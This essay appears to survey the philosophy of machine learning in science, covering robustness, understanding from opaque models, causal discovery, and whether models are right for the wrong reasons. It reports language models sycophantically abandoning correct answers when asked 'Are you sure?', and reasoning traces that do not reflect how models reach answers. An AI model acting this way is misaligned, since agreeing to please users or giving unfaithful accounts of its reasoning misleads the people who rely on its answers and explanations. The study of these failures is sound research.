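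In the germ and fever example, let the target be the error of the rule 0.2C + 0.8S and the modifier be the share of broken thermometers. With a tolerance of 0.3, the rule is robust if the domain runs from 0% to 10%, because the error rises from 0.2 to at most 0.488. It is not robust if the domain runs to 20%, because the error can reach 0.776. The rule that uses only the cause is perfectly robust because its error stays at 1, but a rule that always answers 0 is also perfectly robust, with an error of 2. This is why Freiesleben and Grote say that checking robustness makes sense only for a model that already predicts well enough on its training distribution.

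They also think that a domain of all possible changes rarely makes sense, because any model will fail on some distribution. Within the chosen domain, every change counts equally, however unlikely it is. Their standard is therefore stricter than the probability test for the changes someone lists, but it doesn't cover any others.

A stable non-causal rule can meet both standards. Someone who estimates the tides from the brightness of clear night skies has a rule that will keep working next year, although it would fail if someone installed floodlights. If nobody is likely to install them, that possibility does not prevent knowledge, just as the possibility of painted mules does not. The football rule is different because nothing connected the game to the vote, and each of its correct answers could easily have been wrong.

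### Understanding from a model that nobody can read

Someone can know that a patient has a disease without understanding why. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that scientists can gain understanding from a neural network even if they can't follow its calculations. She thinks the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it models.

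Her comparison is a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether cities could become segregated without racist institutions. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he repeated this until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated, which showed how mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they had done so in any real city. Limited evidence for that came only years later, when researchers studied people's actual preferences. Knowing each coin's path, or whether the model ran on a board or a computer, would not have added to that evidence.

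Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally hard to read:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
- A network called Deep Patient predicts many diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that some of its predictions depend on doctors' decisions to order tests, so link uncertainty is higher.
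- A third guesses whether people are gay or straight from five dating-site photographs, with an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network used grooming and the way people pose, and other evidence counted against the theory.

The third case is good evidence that high accuracy is not enough for understanding. The skin-cancer case is less convincing, because most of the understanding comes from what doctors already knew. Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, argue against Sullivan that our poor understanding of these networks limits what we can understand with them.

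Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues instead that a network trained on real data, unlike Schelling's coins, is already connected to the world by evidence. Scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind the patterns it has found, which she calls *mechanism uncertainty*. This fits the skin-cancer network better, because a doctor may have good reason to accept that a certain look indicates cancer without knowing why the mole became cancerous.

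### Getting from predictions to causes

In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman argues that machine learning can supply causal explanations, but mostly through models built for that purpose. Researchers first need a diagram of which variables affect which, and can then estimate how large the effects are. Machine learning can help with both steps.

One way to find the diagram is to test which variables are independent of each other once others are known. In the fever example, C and S are correlated, but C gives no further information about S once Y is known. A program can infer from this that Y lies between them, but not that the infection causes the fever, because the same independence would hold if the fever caused the infection and the infection caused the dose, or if the infection caused both. Ruling out those two diagrams requires knowledge from outside the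 data.

Other programs score many possible diagrams by how well they fit the data and return the best one. They always give a complete answer, but it is often wrong. Buijsman describes one that trains neural networks to imitate the data under different diagrams. In 100 runs, it found one true causal link 54 times and reported it backwards 35 times. In 95 of the runs, it reported a link that didn't exist, so a scientist who trusted the links that turned up most often would have accepted that false link.

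Researchers can also try to extract causal equations from a network trained only to predict. Buijsman expects these equations to miss common causes and sometimes to break physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, because the network does. He regards them as candidates to test. For example, a program that searched the orbit-predicting network's outputs for a law of force found a different one in each sample.

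### Whether understanding is part of correctness

In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge argues that the ultimate aim of using machine learning in science is to understand phenomena, even if scientists use a particular model only to predict something or clean up data. He describes three ways scientists might gain this understanding. They might study how a successful network makes its predictions and learn a new method from it. They might build a separate theory that matches the network's predictions and explains them. Or they might learn directly from the patterns the network finds, though he expects this to give much weaker understanding.

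Boge doesn't think every user has this aim. At one conference, a speaker asked the audience to choose between a human surgeon whose patients had a 15% chance of dying and a robot surgeon whose patients had a 2% chance, though nobody could explain how the robot worked. All but one chose the human. Explaining the robot might persuade people to accept it, but on Boge's account the explanation would serve the further aim of saving lives with their consent. In law, the ultimate aim might be to establish who is responsible for a decision.

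This supports an objection to making understanding part of correctness. Understanding may be an additional benefit that people want from only some models. A railway timetable can be correct without explaining why the trains run when they do. A false model can also provide understanding. Schelling's coins leave out nearly everything about real neighbourhoods, and they are useful largely because they are so simple. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2020), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that understanding doesn't have to rest on truths, and that the models that predict best may provide less of it.

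The philosopher Alexander Bird argues instead that science aims to produce knowledge. Boge answers that people value knowledge partly because it leads to understanding. Even if he is right about what scientists want, it doesn't follow that a model is incorrect when it fails to provide understanding. Scientists also want models to be cheap to run, but an expensive model can still be correct.

The objection to the causal view is weaker than it may seem, because a rule could follow the process that produces the target even if nobody can read the rule. Knowledge raises a similar difficulty. The same detector can give doctors knowledge at one hospital and not at another, because whether they know depends on their circumstances as well as on the rule.

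### Rewarding right answers

Chang (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, claims that rewarding a system for good outcomes can entrench a false causal model. In his example, packages fall from red shelves 70% of the time, but only because those shelves are near a busy loading dock. On a red shelf far from the dock, 10% would fall. A robot that believed red shelves cause falls would avoid them, drop few packages and earn its reward. Each success would strengthen the false belief until someone moved the shelves.

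Chang proposes adding a penalty for *epistemic regret*, the gap between the effect a system predicts for an action and the effect it observes. The robot would have to put packages on a distant red shelf, see that few fell and revise its model. Chang proves that a false causal model always has a loss above zero under this penalty. That follows almost directly from adding the penalty, and it doesn't show that training will find the true model.

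His experiments used 1,360 short scenarios in which a correlation suggests a causal claim that the scenario doesn't justify. Language models had to say whether the claim was valid. They wrongly accepted it at these rates:

| Model | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% |

Developers have since released much stronger models. The test also has a serious weakness. The right answer was always "no", so a model that rejected all causal claims would have had a perfect score.

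Chang then compared two kinds of feedback on the wrong answers. When he asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% of its errors and GPT-4 Turbo 31.4%. When he named the flaw, such as a failure to consider selection bias, they corrected 77.6% and 90.5%. Gemini corrected all its errors in response to "Are you sure?" alone, which he attributes to a tendency to agree.

These results don't test Chang's claim about rewards, because he trained none of the models. The more specific feedback came from the benchmark's own explanation of the right answer, so it gave the models much of the solution. Chang acknowledges that the experiment measures whether a model can accept a correction, not whether it can find its own mistake. Some of the benchmark's answers are also doubtful. Every model failed six scenarios, and he marks three of them for review. In another of the six, the models said that printing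 money caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s, as many economists would. The argument about rewards is plausible, since a reward that depends only on the answer can't distinguish between two ways of reaching it. Testing it would require an experiment that rewards a system and then checks its causal beliefs.

### Correct answers after invalid steps

Many language models now write out a *reasoning trace*, a series of apparent steps, before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) reports that these steps can be wrong even when the answer is right. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University trained a model only on correct traces, and it still sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct solution. Training it on wrong or irrelevant traces instead did not make it worse at the task. In a 2024 experiment at New York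 University, rows of dots worked in place of readable steps.

Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much each step affected the model's answer. In leading open models, 30% to 60% of the steps had very little effect on answers to mathematics questions, and removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy.

If dots work as well as sentences, the sentences may not be the model's reasons for its answer. The Claude model that described carrying the 1, for example, had added the numbers correctly by another method. An invalid trace is therefore good evidence that people shouldn't rely on the trace as an explanation, but weak evidence that the underlying computation is unsound.

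Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason "so you can trust these things", but she pointed out that AlphaFold is useful even though no one knows how it works. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thought it more productive to discuss what the models can do. Some of the negative findings come from small, open models and may not apply to the strongest ones. The leading companies don't publish the full traces of those stronger models.

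In mathematics, people can often get knowledge from a model without settling this question. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. A mathematician who checks each step of the proof knows the result is true, however the model found it. A doctor usually can't check a model's diagnosis from an X-ray this way before she has to act, so whether she knows it is right depends much more on how well the model does with patients like hers.
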